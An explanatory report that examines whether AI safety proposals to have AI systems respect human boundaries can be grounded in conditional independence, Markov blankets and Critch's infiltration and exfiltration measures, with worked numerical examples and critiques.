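# Can AI safety norms about respecting boundaries rest on conditional independence?

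## What the proposals say, and what conditional independence means

In probability theory, two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two doesn't change any probability about the other. Statisticians also say that the third screens the two off from each other. Since 2022 a small group of AI safety researchers, chiefly Andrew Critch, David Dalrymple (who writes as "davidad") and Chris Lakin, has tried to use this notion to state the rule that powerful AI systems should respect boundaries, above all those of people. A boundary, or membrane, is the part of a system through which influence between its inside and its surroundings ought to pass.

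A household robot that looks after an elderly woman must not cut into her body, slip a sedative into her tea, or connect itself to her nerves and move her arm for her. One way to prevent this would be to teach the robot everything she values and have it act on that. The boundary proposal would skip most of this teaching and instead tell the robot where the woman begins and ends, and that what goes on inside is hers to control. The question is how far a definition based on conditional independence can specify which boundaries the robot has to respect and what would count as wrongly crossing one.

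### What the proposers are after

Critch's definition is the broadest. He defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace, in a short passage reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023). His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, a national border, and the separation between two social groups that keep away from each other. He means something about living systems in general, not just any constraint or social norm. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) lists eight open problems in AI alignment that he expects a good definition to help with, including confining an AI to a box and getting an AI not to optimize harder than its task requires.

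Critch's version is distinctive mainly because he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. He therefore avoids saying that humans *prefer* that some boundary be respected. On the ordinary view, the robot should keep out of the woman's body because she wants it to, or would if asked. Critch would rather have the robot recognise the boundary first, without relying on what she wants.

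Davidad's aim is more openly moral. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, he says his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm and against disrespecting people's autonomy. At its most ambitious, the project would add a third injunction, against excluding humans from cooperation. He takes the distinction between the three from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity. Davidad says he has not thought much about the third, but the idea is roughly that a very capable AI might model a person's internal workings so well that it no longer needs to treat her as a player in the game, and could treat her as part of the environment. If boundaries identify the humans in the AI's world, its designers could define a cooperative game in which those humans count as players anyway.

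The boundaries davidad cares about are those of moral patients, beings whose treatment matters for its own sake. These are mainly humans, to some degree animals and plants, and perhaps nations and institutions. The work on boundaries is one part of a larger safety plan, the Open Agency Architecture. Lakin says in the same dialogue that davidad had about £50 million from the British government over three years for this plan.

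Lakin, who has done most to collect and explain the others' work, wants to define safety. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), he suggests that an agent's safety might largely consist in the preservation of its membrane. A bacterium survives only as long as its membrane holds. A nation stays sovereign only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can fend off manipulation. On this view, respecting a bacterium means leaving its membrane undisrupted, which doesn't require finding out what the bacterium would like. Lakin acknowledges that an intact membrane keeps someone safe and in control of what is inside it, but doesn't guarantee that her life goes well. He also doubts that intact membranes are all there is to safety, though he thinks they get at "a good chunk" of it.

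Davidad agrees, and accepts that an AI would need separate instructions about things like clean air and clean water, which don't obviously fall within anybody's boundary. So none of the three claims that respecting boundaries is all of ethics, or even all of AI safety, and pointing out that it isn't does not count against them. This report examines their narrower claim that boundaries are a good place to start and that there is a mathematical definition of them.

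### Why boundaries and not values

Part of the appeal is that there is less to specify. In *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023), Lakin sets out the reasoning he attributes to davidad. Ideally the first very powerful AI would understand and serve everything humans value. That looks extremely hard. It might be easier to take the risk of catastrophe off the table first and work out the rest later, and for that first step the AI needs only some minimum part of morality. The trouble is saying which part, and boundaries are the candidate, because they seem to explain what is bad about a range of acts whose badness is otherwise hard to pin down. (Davidad's conjecture that some short list of prohibitions would be enough for this purpose goes by the name of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.)

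Lakin quotes an example from an explainer of davidad's plan that shows how minimal this standard is. An AI following it would have grounds to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, because those causes come from outside a person's boundary. It would probably have no grounds to cure cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary and treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary.

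Davidad has also placed the idea between two better-known targets, "human values" as a whole and corrigibility. In a comment quoted in Lakin's compilation, he wrote that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. A corrigible AI lets its makers correct it or switch it off. He objects that corrigibility is unnatural for an agent and passes the buck, presumably because a corrigible AI leaves whoever is correcting it to decide what to do.

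The other reason matters more for what follows because it involves statistics. Critch holds that preferences are subjective and that an outsider can only infer them from what someone does. But he claims that different observers can often detect the same boundary just by counting the bits of information that some variables carry about others. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he hedges this claim, writing that the preservation of boundaries has a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning".

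Critch then conjectures that people and other agents with very different interests are more likely to settle on norms for dealing with each other if each of them can state and check those norms in shared terms. Information and causation are among the most widely shared terms, so parties might converge on respect for boundaries without having to negotiate it from scratch. Critch labels this as speculation, though he suspects that a version of it could be proved as a theorem. He cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of principles for research on human subjects, as an existing code of roughly this kind. He reads it as instructions to a powerful non-human institution, science, on how to treat human beings, and respect for autonomy is one of its strongest principles.

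Not everyone agrees that boundaries are objective in this way, but the claim is hard to assess without knowing what counting bits involves.

### Screening off, in numbers

Start with three quantities, X, Y and Z, each of which can take various values. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when, for every value z that Z can take,

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z).

The bar means "given". Wherever the probabilities exist, the condition can also be written as P(x | y, z) = P(x | z), which means that someone who knows z has no reason to change her estimate of x when she learns y. X and Y may still be very closely related, as long as Z already provides any information about X that Y would.

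Independence in this sense either holds or fails, and real systems hardly ever satisfy it exactly, so one wants a measure of how far off they are. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the uncertainty (the technical word is entropy) is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable with two outcomes, one of which has probability p, is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, and 0 bits when the result is certain. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y lowers the uncertainty about X. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. *Conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z), is the average amount by which learning Y lowers the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It is zero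 exactly when X and Y are independent given Z.

A toy case shows how the two measures come apart. Let E be something in a person's environment, say whether the kettle is whistling (1) or not (0), and suppose it is a fair coin. Let B be the state of her boundary, here whether her ear registers a whistle. B copies E with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. Let V be something inside her, whether she believes that the kettle is whistling, and let V copy B in the same way, with probability 0.9. (The letter V is for *viscera*, Critch's word for the inside of a living system.) The influence runs in a chain, E → B → V. An onlooker who wants to guess V is then in one of these positions:

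| What the onlooker knows | Probability that V = 1 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 |
| E = 1 | 0.82 |
| E = 0 | 0.18 |
| B = 1 | 0.90 |
| B = 1 and E = 1 | 0.90 |
| B = 1 and E = 0 | 0.90 |

The 0.82 is the chance that both copies are faithful (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) plus the chance that both go wrong and cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Without E, the uncertainty about V is 1 bit. With E, it is H(0.82), or 0.68 bits. The kettle therefore provides about 0.32 bits of information about what the woman believes, less than the 0.53 bits from B, because each step loses some of the signal.

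The last three rows of the table show that once the onlooker knows B, the probability stays at 0.90 whatever the kettle is doing. The conditional mutual information between E and V given B is zero, so B screens V off from E. E and V are still causally connected, but all of the influence between them goes through B.

Now suppose that in one round out of ten, at random, V copies the kettle directly, and in the other nine it copies B as before. Given B = 1, the probability that V = 1 is now 0.91 if the kettle is whistling and 0.81 if it isn't. E therefore adds a little information about V beyond what B provides. Averaged over the cases, the conditional mutual information is about 0.006 bits. It is this small, even though the direct route takes over completely a tenth of the time, because the ear and the kettle agree in nine rounds out of ten, so most of the information that the direct route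 carries is already in B. Critch's measures of leakage through a boundary, infiltration and exfiltration, are built from conditional mutual information of this kind.

With the toy case in hand it is easier to see what he means by objectivity. An onlooker with a long record of E, B and V could tally how often each combination turned up, work out the two figures, and find that B lies between the other two. She wouldn't need to know what the woman wants, or whether she wants anything. A second onlooker with the same record would get the same figures. (Both of them need a record of V, of course, and V is the part on the inside.)

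### Markov blankets

Real systems have far more than three variables. In a larger system, a set of variables that screens off another set from the rest is called a *Markov blanket*. Once you know the values of the variables in the blanket, the set it screens off is independent of all the remaining variables. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for work with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first.

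*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues) describes the three ways three nodes can be connected. In a chain, the middle node screens off the ends, as B did above. In a fork, one node has arrows to two others, and this common cause screens off its effects. For example, two neighbours' lawns tend to be wet on the same days, but for someone who already knows whether it rained, seeing one lawn doesn't help predict the state of the other. In the third arrangement, two causes have arrows into one common effect. The causes start out independent, but learning the effect makes them dependent.

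A physical barrier between a person and her surroundings does not guarantee that the two are independent once the barrier's state is known. Skin temperature, for example, depends on both the surrounding air and the blood flow beneath the skin. Suppose for simplicity that air temperature and blood flow are independent. A nurse who knows only the room temperature then learns nothing about the patient's circulation. But if she feels that the patient's skin is cold and then notices that the room is warm, she has reason to worry about the circulation, because the room temperature is informative about blood flow once she knows the state of the skin.

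A node's blanket consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes it has arrows into), and, because of this third arrangement, its co-parents (the other parents of its children). In the example that Bruineberg and colleagues draw, two parents, two children and two co-parents together shield one node from the rest of a network of twenty variables. In the skin example, the blanket of the blood flow consists of the skin temperature and the air temperature. The air temperature is part of the environment, but it belongs to the blanket because it is a co-parent.

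Pearl calls any set of variables that shields a variable from the rest of the network a Markov blanket, even if the set includes more variables than it needs. All the other variables in the network taken together are therefore always a blanket. He calls a blanket a *Markov boundary* if no variable can be removed from it without breaking the shield. Bruineberg and colleagues, like many writers, use "Markov blanket" for this minimal set. The word "boundary" in Pearl's term means a set of variables in a model and doesn't imply a physical barrier such as a skin or a fence.

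*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) starts with a human whose state at each moment influences her state at the next, then adds an environment that does the same, and then some kind of boundary between them. In the finished diagram, as Lakin's post on formalizing safety explains, no arrow runs directly between the agent and its environment. Ideally, all influence between them goes through the membrane, for instance through the skin. If information gets across some other way, something has pierced the membrane, and the number of bits that got across measures how badly.

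### Two questions

In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin proposes that much of AI safety would follow if people could locate the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protect them. Davidad agrees with this and with Lakin's suggestion that Markov blankets are the natural tool for locating the boundaries.

But "important" leaves open which boundaries matter, and "protect" leaves open what counts as a wrongful crossing. The figures in the kettle example would be the same if V were a thermostat's reading and B its sensor, and nobody thinks that a robot wrongs a thermostat by opening it up. Similarly, the conditional mutual information is 0.006 bits whether the side door, the route by which V sometimes copied the kettle directly, was a hearing implant that the woman had asked for or a device that somebody put in her head while she slept.

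A reader who commented on the dialogue raised one puzzle of each sort. The first was when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. The second was how much of which toxins a person may expose someone else to before it becomes a violation, given that everybody breathes out carbon dioxide near other people and many serve them alcohol.

The robot's norm has to specify both whose boundaries count and what makes crossing one wrongful, because either is of little use without the other. If the robot knows only that the woman's skin is a boundary that matters, it can't tell the district nurse's needle from a burglar's knife, so it has to block both or let both through. Even with a perfect account of wrongful crossing, it may refuse to wash her hands because washing would violate the bacteria's boundaries, unless it also has an account of whose boundaries count.

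## Critch's definition of a boundary and its measures of leakage

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, from October 2022, Critch is really defining a living system, and the boundary comes in as one of its parts. On his account a living system is

- (a) a part of the world,
- (b) with a boundary that approximately separates its viscera, causally, from the rest of the world,
- (c) where the boundary has active features that direct influence outward and passive features that direct it inward,
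- (d) and where the boundary and viscera together make decisions in a way that perpetuates these four properties.

Clauses (a) to (c) lead to the two measures of leakage, infiltration and exfiltration. People usually mean these measures when they talk about defining boundaries statistically. Clause (d) adds a requirement that screening off alone can't meet, and shorter versions of the proposal tend to omit this clause.

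### The world in four parts

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The present therefore screens off the future from the past. Each state includes every detail of the world at that moment and is not anyone's simplified picture of it. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state, and T together with a distribution over starting states gives a probability for every possible history. Critch knows that a single line of time steps leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

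He then factors each state into four parts. For the elderly woman with the household robot, the viscera V would be her organs, brain, beliefs and desires. The passive boundary P would be what her eyes, ears and skin register, and the active boundary A would be her speech and the movements of her limbs. The environment E is everything else, including the robot. Complete states must correspond one to one with combinations of V, A, P and E, so that the four parts together capture the whole state without overlap.

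Each part is a function of the whole state and does not have to be a region of space. The woman's viscera can therefore move with her from the kitchen to the hall, and a firewall can have a boundary without a physical surface.

The division of the boundary into A and P is more contentious. A feature belongs to A if the viscera primarily control it, and to P if the environment does. Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of Cartesian frames also divides the world into an agent and its environment, objected in a comment on the post that some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. For example, the skin temperature in the nurse's example depends on both the air and the blood. Garrabrant would rather let A and P overlap. A would then be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and P the smallest part that contains all the information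 flowing from the environment.

Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side had more control over it, as measured by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit among contributors according to what each adds. Garrabrant accepted that this produces a clean split by definition, but he doubted that the resulting categories would be natural. The doubt matters because Critch's formulas treat the two parts very differently. They allow the environment any amount of direct influence on P but count any direct effect on A as a leak. If skin temperature falls just on the A side of the line, opening a window counts as infiltrating the woman.

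Still, Garrabrant thought the directions were the post's main improvement on his own view. He had been thinking of ordinary screening off, which is symmetric. If B screens V off from E, it also screens E off from V. This condition doesn't specify which way influence runs, or which parts of the boundary are for perceiving and which are for acting.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Between one time step and the next, the environment must not directly affect the viscera or the active boundary, and the viscera must not directly affect the environment or the passive boundary. All other direct influences are allowed. For example, when a kettle whistles, a person's ear registers the sound, she comes to believe the kettle is whistling, her arm moves, and the kettle comes off the stove, with each event one time step after the last.

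If the robot connects itself to her nerves and moves her arm, E acts on A without going through her perceptions. A scanner that reads her thoughts from outside her skull gives V a direct influence on E. Direct influence of V on P is harder to avoid because it is common in bodies. For example, her pupils widen when she is frightened, which changes what her retinas register. We can fix this by counting the pupils as part of the active boundary, as long as someone thinks to do so. The retinas still depend on the pupils, but A is allowed to influence P.

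Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, so Critch measures the failures with conditional mutual information:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Suppose an onlooker knows the woman's viscera and her whole boundary at time t, and wants to predict her viscera and actions at the next step. Infiltration at t is how much it would help, on average, to know the environment at t as well. Exfiltration at t is how much it would help, on average, to know her viscera at t if the onlooker already knew the environment and the boundary and wanted to predict the next environment and her next perceptions. "Agg" combines the figures for all the time steps. Critch leaves the method open, and it could be an average, an average that discounts later times, or the maximum.

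When both quantities are zero, Critch calls the result a perfect information boundary. Usually they are only small, and he calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because there is some leakage, and directed because the inward and outward channels are distinct. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) also treats conditional independence as a matter of degree. It gives every point in a space a density between 0 and 1, according to how independent the internal and external states are given the local blanket. In that account, inference and action can be defined only where the density is below 1, because at 1 nothing outside affects the inside.

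Critch's perfect boundary is much less isolating than that. Infiltration measures only influence that doesn't pass through P, so the environment can still affect the viscera through P in two steps, and can even determine them completely. If her ear copies the kettle's state perfectly and her belief copies her ear's state perfectly, the kettle completely determines her belief, but infiltration is zero.

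### A worked example

Suppose E and P are independent fair coins, tossed again at every step, and A plays no role. With probability ε, the next V copies E; otherwise it copies P. So ε is how often the environment affects V directly, bypassing P. Nobody can see which coin V copied at a given step.

Suppose an onlooker knows only P, and P = 1. The next V is 1 if it copied P, which has probability 1 − ε, or if it copied E and E was also 1, which has probability ε/2. So V matches P with probability 1 − ε/2, and the onlooker's uncertainty about V is H(ε/2), where H is the entropy of a biased coin as before.

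Now let the onlooker learn E as well. Half the time E and P agree, in which case V is certain to match them both and no uncertainty is left. The other half of the time they disagree, and V follows E with probability ε, so the uncertainty is H(ε). On average that makes ½ H(ε). Infiltration is the difference between the two:

Infiltration = H(ε/2) − ½ H(ε)

| ε, how often V copies E directly | Infiltration in bits |
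|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 |

For small ε, infiltration is close to ε/2 bits. At ε = 1, the woman's next inner state equals the environment's previous state and her perceptions contribute nothing, so infiltration is one bit, the most a single coin can supply.

### What the figure depends on

In the example, ε is the obvious measure of how far the environment has taken her over. Infiltration tracks ε there, but it also depends on several choices unrelated to ε.

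Both quantities depend on the probability distribution over histories, which Critch calls φ. The example assumed that E and P were independent. If ε stays at 0.1 but P agrees with E 90% of the time, infiltration falls from 0.05 to 0.03 bits. It is about 0.007 bits at 99% agreement and zero if they always agree. (The kettle example gave 0.006 bits at 90% because V also made random errors in copying the ear, which helped to hide the leak.) In all these cases V copies E directly exactly a tenth of the time, but this is harder to detect when P usually carries the same information. So zero infiltration does not strictly imply that the forbidden arrow from E to V is missing from the causal diagram, only that the arrow made no detectable difference in the histories that φ makes likely.

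It also follows that infiltration is an average over what might have happened, rather than a property of a single event. Before a robot can tell whether an act it is about to take would infiltrate the woman, it has to place that act in some range of alternatives.

How infiltration is combined across time steps also makes a large difference. Suppose a device overrides the woman completely for the same second each day, contributing one bit of infiltration then and none otherwise. With one-second steps, the daily average is about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, and the maximum is one bit. Both figures are correct, but a norm that caps the average would permit the device, and one that caps the maximum would treat a device that overrides her all day as no worse than this one.

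Critch mentions the length of the time steps as something to add in future work and doesn't think it crucial.

The length of the time step can change infiltration a good deal. Suppose that at each step the ear copies the kettle's state from one step earlier, and the belief copies the ear's state from one step earlier. All influence goes through the ear, so infiltration is zero. If we describe the same world using only every second step, information passes from the kettle through the ear to the belief within one of these longer steps. If the kettle's state is a fresh coin toss each time, the ear's state at the start of a long step doesn't help predict the belief at the end of it, while the kettle's state predicts it perfectly. Infiltration is now one bit, the largest value it can have here, although nothing about the woman or the kettle has changed.

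Steps that are too short cause the opposite problem. If the boundary is a layer of space around the body, and the steps are so short that nothing can cross the layer in one step, then anything that reaches the viscera, whether a knife or a sound, must first have been in the layer. The formula counts the knife as bypassing the boundary only if the factoring treats the blade as part of the environment even while it is passing through the skin.

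The factoring is also an input. In the worked example, let P be the woman's natural ear and E the signal from a hearing implant, and let ε be 0.9, so that she hears mostly through the implant. Infiltration is then 0.76 bits. If the robot instead classes the implant as part of her passive boundary and the ear as environment, infiltration computed from the same record is 0.05 bits. One could tell the robot to prefer whichever factoring leaks less, which is presumably how it would have to find boundaries anyway. It would then count the implant as part of her, whether or not she had asked for it.

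Critch claims that different observers can agree on where a boundary is by counting bits. They can if they share a factoring, a time step, a distribution and a record. The record is an idealisation, because his variables describe everything in the world and real observers have only a summary. Suppose the woman recognises the kettle by its pitch, but an observer records only whether her ear registers a sound. To this observer, she seems to get information from the kettle that didn't pass through her ear, so the count shows a leak that doesn't exist. Critch says he might treat compressed variables in a later post.

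### The decision rule

Clause (d) requires the system to make decisions, so Critch needs a way to say what its decisions are. A *decision rule* r takes the present viscera, active boundary and passive boundary and returns probabilities for the next viscera and the next actions:

r : (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) → probabilities for (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁)

The rule does not take the environment as an input. It might be a neural network, or a procedure that updates beliefs on new evidence and then picks at random among fairly good options, since Critch considers only the rule's inputs and outputs. Because V includes memories, a rule can describe someone who learns.

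The counterpart of a decision rule is a *situation rule*, which predicts the next environment and the next perceptions from the present environment and boundary, without using the viscera. A perfect decision rule requires zero infiltration, and a perfect situation rule requires zero exfiltration.

The *description error* of a decision rule r is the gap between what r predicts and what the true transition function T makes likely. Critch suggests two ways to measure it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with r when the truth is T. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one set of predictions into the other. He requires only that the error be zero exactly when r and T agree for every combination of states.

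If T and the rule make the same predictions, infiltration must be zero. The rule doesn't take the environment E as an input, so neither its predictions nor T's vary with E. Someone who knows V, A and P therefore learns nothing more about the next V and A from E, which is what zero infiltration means.

The converse fails for a rule fixed in advance. Zero infiltration guarantees that some rule fits perfectly, at least for the combinations of states that occur, but it may not be the rule fixed in advance. If ε is 0 in the worked example, the next V always copies P and nothing leaks, but a rule that predicts the opposite value to P is wrong every time.

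With the Kullback–Leibler version, and averaging over the same distribution of histories, the relation is exact:

description error at a time step = infiltration at that step + misfit

Here the misfit is how far r falls short of the best rule that doesn't use E. At ε = 0.1, the best such rule predicts that V will match P with probability 0.95. Its error of 0.05 bits is the infiltration, which no rule can avoid without using information from outside the woman. A rule that predicts a match with probability 0.9 has an error of about 0.08 bits, of which 0.02 bits are misfit.

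Either part of the error can change without the other. An illness that starts within the body, or a change of character that no memory explains, could make an old description of the woman useless even if nothing has leaked in. Critch also warns against treating a low description error as a sign of good decisions, since it measures how well the rule predicts what the system does. If the woman reliably spends her pension on lottery tickets, a rule that predicts this fits her very well, and the measure would give the robot no reason to stop her.

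### A boundary that keeps itself going

Clause (d) refers to itself, since it requires the system's decisions to perpetuate four properties, one of which is that its decisions perpetuate all four. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular and treats it as a fixed-point condition, meaning that the system must keep itself the kind of system that perpetuates these properties. He includes the clause because systems that decide in favour of their own continuation tend to last, so there are more of them to observe.

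Critch makes the clause precise by adding up the description error over a period. If the total is small, the rule is a *good fit* for that period. Infiltration then can't have been large, so the boundary stayed more or less intact. The system also didn't do anything that made the rule stop being true of it. If the woman had walked off a cliff, the rule that described her until then would have failed soon afterwards. He sums up this second consequence by saying that the system makes sufficiently self-preserving choices.

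A matching condition applies to the environment, which must stay hospitable enough for a situation rule to keep working. Critch offers this as a possible definition of having a niche. An organism survives only if neither rule undermines its own future validity or the other's.

So in its fullest form the proposal already requires more than conditional independence. Screening off at a moment is a relation among variables that could hold by accident and disappear a moment later. Clause (d) also requires a process that continues over time and helps cause its own continuation. A result from a related approach suggests why something like this is needed. *Causal blankets* (2020) develops a way to find loops of perception and action directly in data, by picking out the sensory and active variables that make a difference to what happens next. It proves that every random process made of two parts has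 a blanket in its sense, although how useful that description is depends on how the two parts are integrated. Critch's definition is different, so the theorem doesn't carry over to it. But if blankets of one reasonable kind are this common, having a blanket can't be what distinguishes a woman from her furniture.

It is less clear that the formal version of clause (d) captures what its wording means. Any function with the right inputs and outputs counts as a decision rule, including "stay as you are", and a vase in a locked cabinet follows that rule for decades with hardly any error. To say that the cabinet preserves the vase, whereas the woman preserves herself, is to make a claim about what would have happened if the vase or the woman had behaved differently. A small description error is no evidence for that claim. The good-fit condition doesn't test it, although Critch's model could in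 principle be used to do so, because T assigns probabilities to what follows any state, including states that never occur.

Strengthening the clause in this way would exclude the vase, but it would also begin to exclude people. A patient on a ventilator does little to maintain her own boundary, and a newborn does not do much more. Another reader of Critch's post asked what happens to the boundary of someone who gradually loses agency over the years before death. Read strictly, clause (d) implies that there is less and less of a living system to respect during those years, which is when that person has most to fear from a careless robot. The clause may work well enough as part of a definition of life, which is how Critch offered it, but as a test of whom to protect, it seems to give the least protection to the people who need it most.

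### Lakin's shorter version

The simplified versions omit clause (d). Critch (2023) himself omitted it the following March, in the short passage that describes boundaries as an approximate causal separation of regions. That looser wording covers fences and social groups that avoid each other, neither of which obviously makes decisions.

Lakin's September 2023 post on Markov blankets simplifies Critch's definition the most. He presents it as a conceptual distillation of Critch's post, and it defines boundary violations in one line as "infiltration across human Markov blankets." The definition includes neither a decision rule nor a description error. Lakin also merges the active and passive boundaries into a single B, though he says a more thorough version would have kept them separate.

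Merging them means that some infiltrations no longer count as violations. Suppose someone takes hold of the woman's wrist and signs a cheque with her hand. Under Critch's formula, this is infiltration, because the environment has acted directly on A. In Lakin's diagram, the hand is part of B and the environment is allowed to act on B, so there is no violation as long as nothing affects her insides without going through B. The robot that moves her arm for her might not commit a violation either, depending on whether her nerves belong to B or to V.

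In other cases the definition counts too much as a violation. Lakin accepts that no real person has a leakproof blanket, and gives the example of viruses in the air that affect him in ways he can't control. By his definition these are violations, even if nobody did anything wrong. He adds that humans actively work to minimise such leakage. This restores some of what clause (d) was for, but as a remark about humans, not as part of the definition. He sets aside leakage in the other direction, exfiltration, in a footnote. He likens it to privacy and thinks it would be nice to prevent, but isn't sure that anyone except the person concerned reasonably could. That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly in the case of a household robot, which could at least refrain from scanning her brain.

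Critch distinguished crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two paramecia, single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA, cross each other's boundaries without violating them, because each acts on its own decision rule. Defining violation as infiltration leaves out the decision rule, so the definition can't make this distinction. It also has to specify "human" explicitly, because of cases like the thermostat.

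## Whether screening off picks out the boundaries that matter

Lakin had to include the word "human" in his definition of a violation because Markov blankets are everywhere. The household robot has to distinguish the elderly woman from her furniture, the bacteria on her hands and the company that delivers her groceries, and it has to know that she is the one to protect. An adequate definition would have to separate agents from inert objects, track an agent as it moves, and specify which agents' boundaries matter. Conditional independence can partly separate agents from inert objects. It can track a moving agent only with a good deal of extra structure, and it does very little to determine whose boundaries matter.

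### Everything has a blanket

Every node in a Bayesian network has a Markov blanket. Beck and Ramstead (2025), who hope to build a general theory of objects on Markov blankets, concede in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that every snapshot of every microscopic element has one. On their account, finding a blanket shows only that you could divide the system there.

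By this standard, a rock's outer layer is a very good blanket. Heat, moisture and impacts reach the middle of the rock through that layer, so someone who knew the layer's state would learn almost nothing more about the middle from the weather. The layer may also last a million years, far longer than any skin. One can also draw nested blankets around a liver cell, the liver, the woman, her household and her town, and even around half of the liver cell. A robot ordered to leave every blanket alone couldn't move a chair, because the chair has one too.

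Bruineberg and colleagues were writing about the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. It describes organisms, and self-organising systems generally, as if they were drawing inferences about their surroundings, and its proponents use Markov blankets to say where such a system ends. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this confuses two kinds of blanket. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a statistical model that a scientist can use to work out which variables to ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a border in the world, between an agent and its environment. Nobody disputes Pearl blankets, but inferring a Friston blanket from one requires further premises about what agents are, and the conclusion then depends mostly on those premises.

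Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" shows where the extra premises enter. Particles drift through a thick fluid, pushing each other and interacting electrochemically at short range, until they settle into a blob. Friston then recorded which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and traced their parents, children and co-parents. On a plot, this blanket forms a ring around the eight that looks a lot like a cell membrane. But Friston chose in advance how many particles would be inside. He also counted only the electrochemical influences and left out the mechanical ones, a choice for which Bruineberg and colleagues can find no justification. And since the particles affect only their near neighbours, we should expect the blanket of a tight cluster to look like a ring.

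We have to choose an inside before we can find its blanket, and different choices can put the same variable in different places. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer sets off neurons in the spinal cord that make the leg kick. A command from the patient's cortex can set off the same neurons. In the network that Bruineberg and colleagues draw for this reflex, if we take the cortical command as the inside, the hammer is part of the blanket, as a co-parent. If we take the spinal neurons as the inside, the hammer and the cortical command are both in the blanket, and the patient's intention to kick and the doctor's intention to tap are both in the environment. Both blankets are correct for the same network. We have to know already that the patient is one person and the doctor another to prefer the blanket that keeps the patient together.

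The available data also limit the choice. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that brain scans that record activity only region by region can't support a model of single neurons, so they can't reveal a blanket around a neuron. Similarly, a robot whose only data about the woman came from the electricity meter might find the boundary around her household but wouldn't find the one at her skin.

Some researchers have replied in print that the contrast between the two kinds of blanket is too sharp. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning about mixing them up but would put blankets on a continuum from modelling tools to real features of the world. The boundary proposal could accommodate this, since Critch claimed only a relatively objective meaning for boundaries. If many observers with different instruments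 kept finding the same blanket, it would be real enough to base a norm on. One could also reply that a theory of agents needn't give each agent exactly one boundary, since a person may have several. But if the skin, the flat and the family are all real borders, the robot still has to be told which of them to protect.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) goes further the other way and puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder." It argues that a creature needs a causal model of the world and of its own boundary with the world to work out what its actions bring about, and that Friston blankets are too flexible to preserve the difference between watching and intervening. If this is right, the boundary the robot respects will be the one in its model of the woman, which may differ from the one in her own model. She may think of her hearing aid as part of her while the robot classifies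 it as an appliance.

Critch's clause (d) requires a system's decisions to perpetuate its own boundary. Read strictly, this excludes rocks and the vase in the cabinet. A flame arguably still qualifies, because it maintains its boundary by heating the next stretch of fuse until that ignites, and Critch's notion of a decision is loose enough to cover this. Bacteria, tumours and companies qualify too. The clause separates things that keep themselves going from things that merely last, but a robot that used it to decide which boundaries to respect would have a reason not to put out a candle flame.

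### An agent that moves

Even if we somehow settle that the woman is the system we want, her Markov blanket still has to contain her as she moves. Sam Eisenstat, who works on the theory of agents, argued that ordinary Markov blankets cannot do this. Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, published the argument in 2023.

A physical model of the woman's flat might divide the space into small cells, with one variable for the contents of each cell at each moment. At noon she will be in the hall if the telephone rings there, and in the kitchen otherwise. We want a set of variables that screens her off at noon. If we draw the blanket around part of the kitchen, she is outside it on days when the phone rings. If we draw it around both rooms, she is always inside, but so are the table and the coat rack. No fixed set of cells contains all of her and nothing else in both cases. The argument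 doesn't apply to an agent that stays still or moves predictably, but hardly anything we would call an agent does either.

Waiting to see where she goes wouldn't settle where the blanket lies, because conditional independence is a property of the whole probability distribution, over days with and without a phone call, and what happens on one day can't change it. If we knew the value of every variable, all of them would be trivially independent, since no further news could change our minds about anything, and any set of variables would then count as a blanket.

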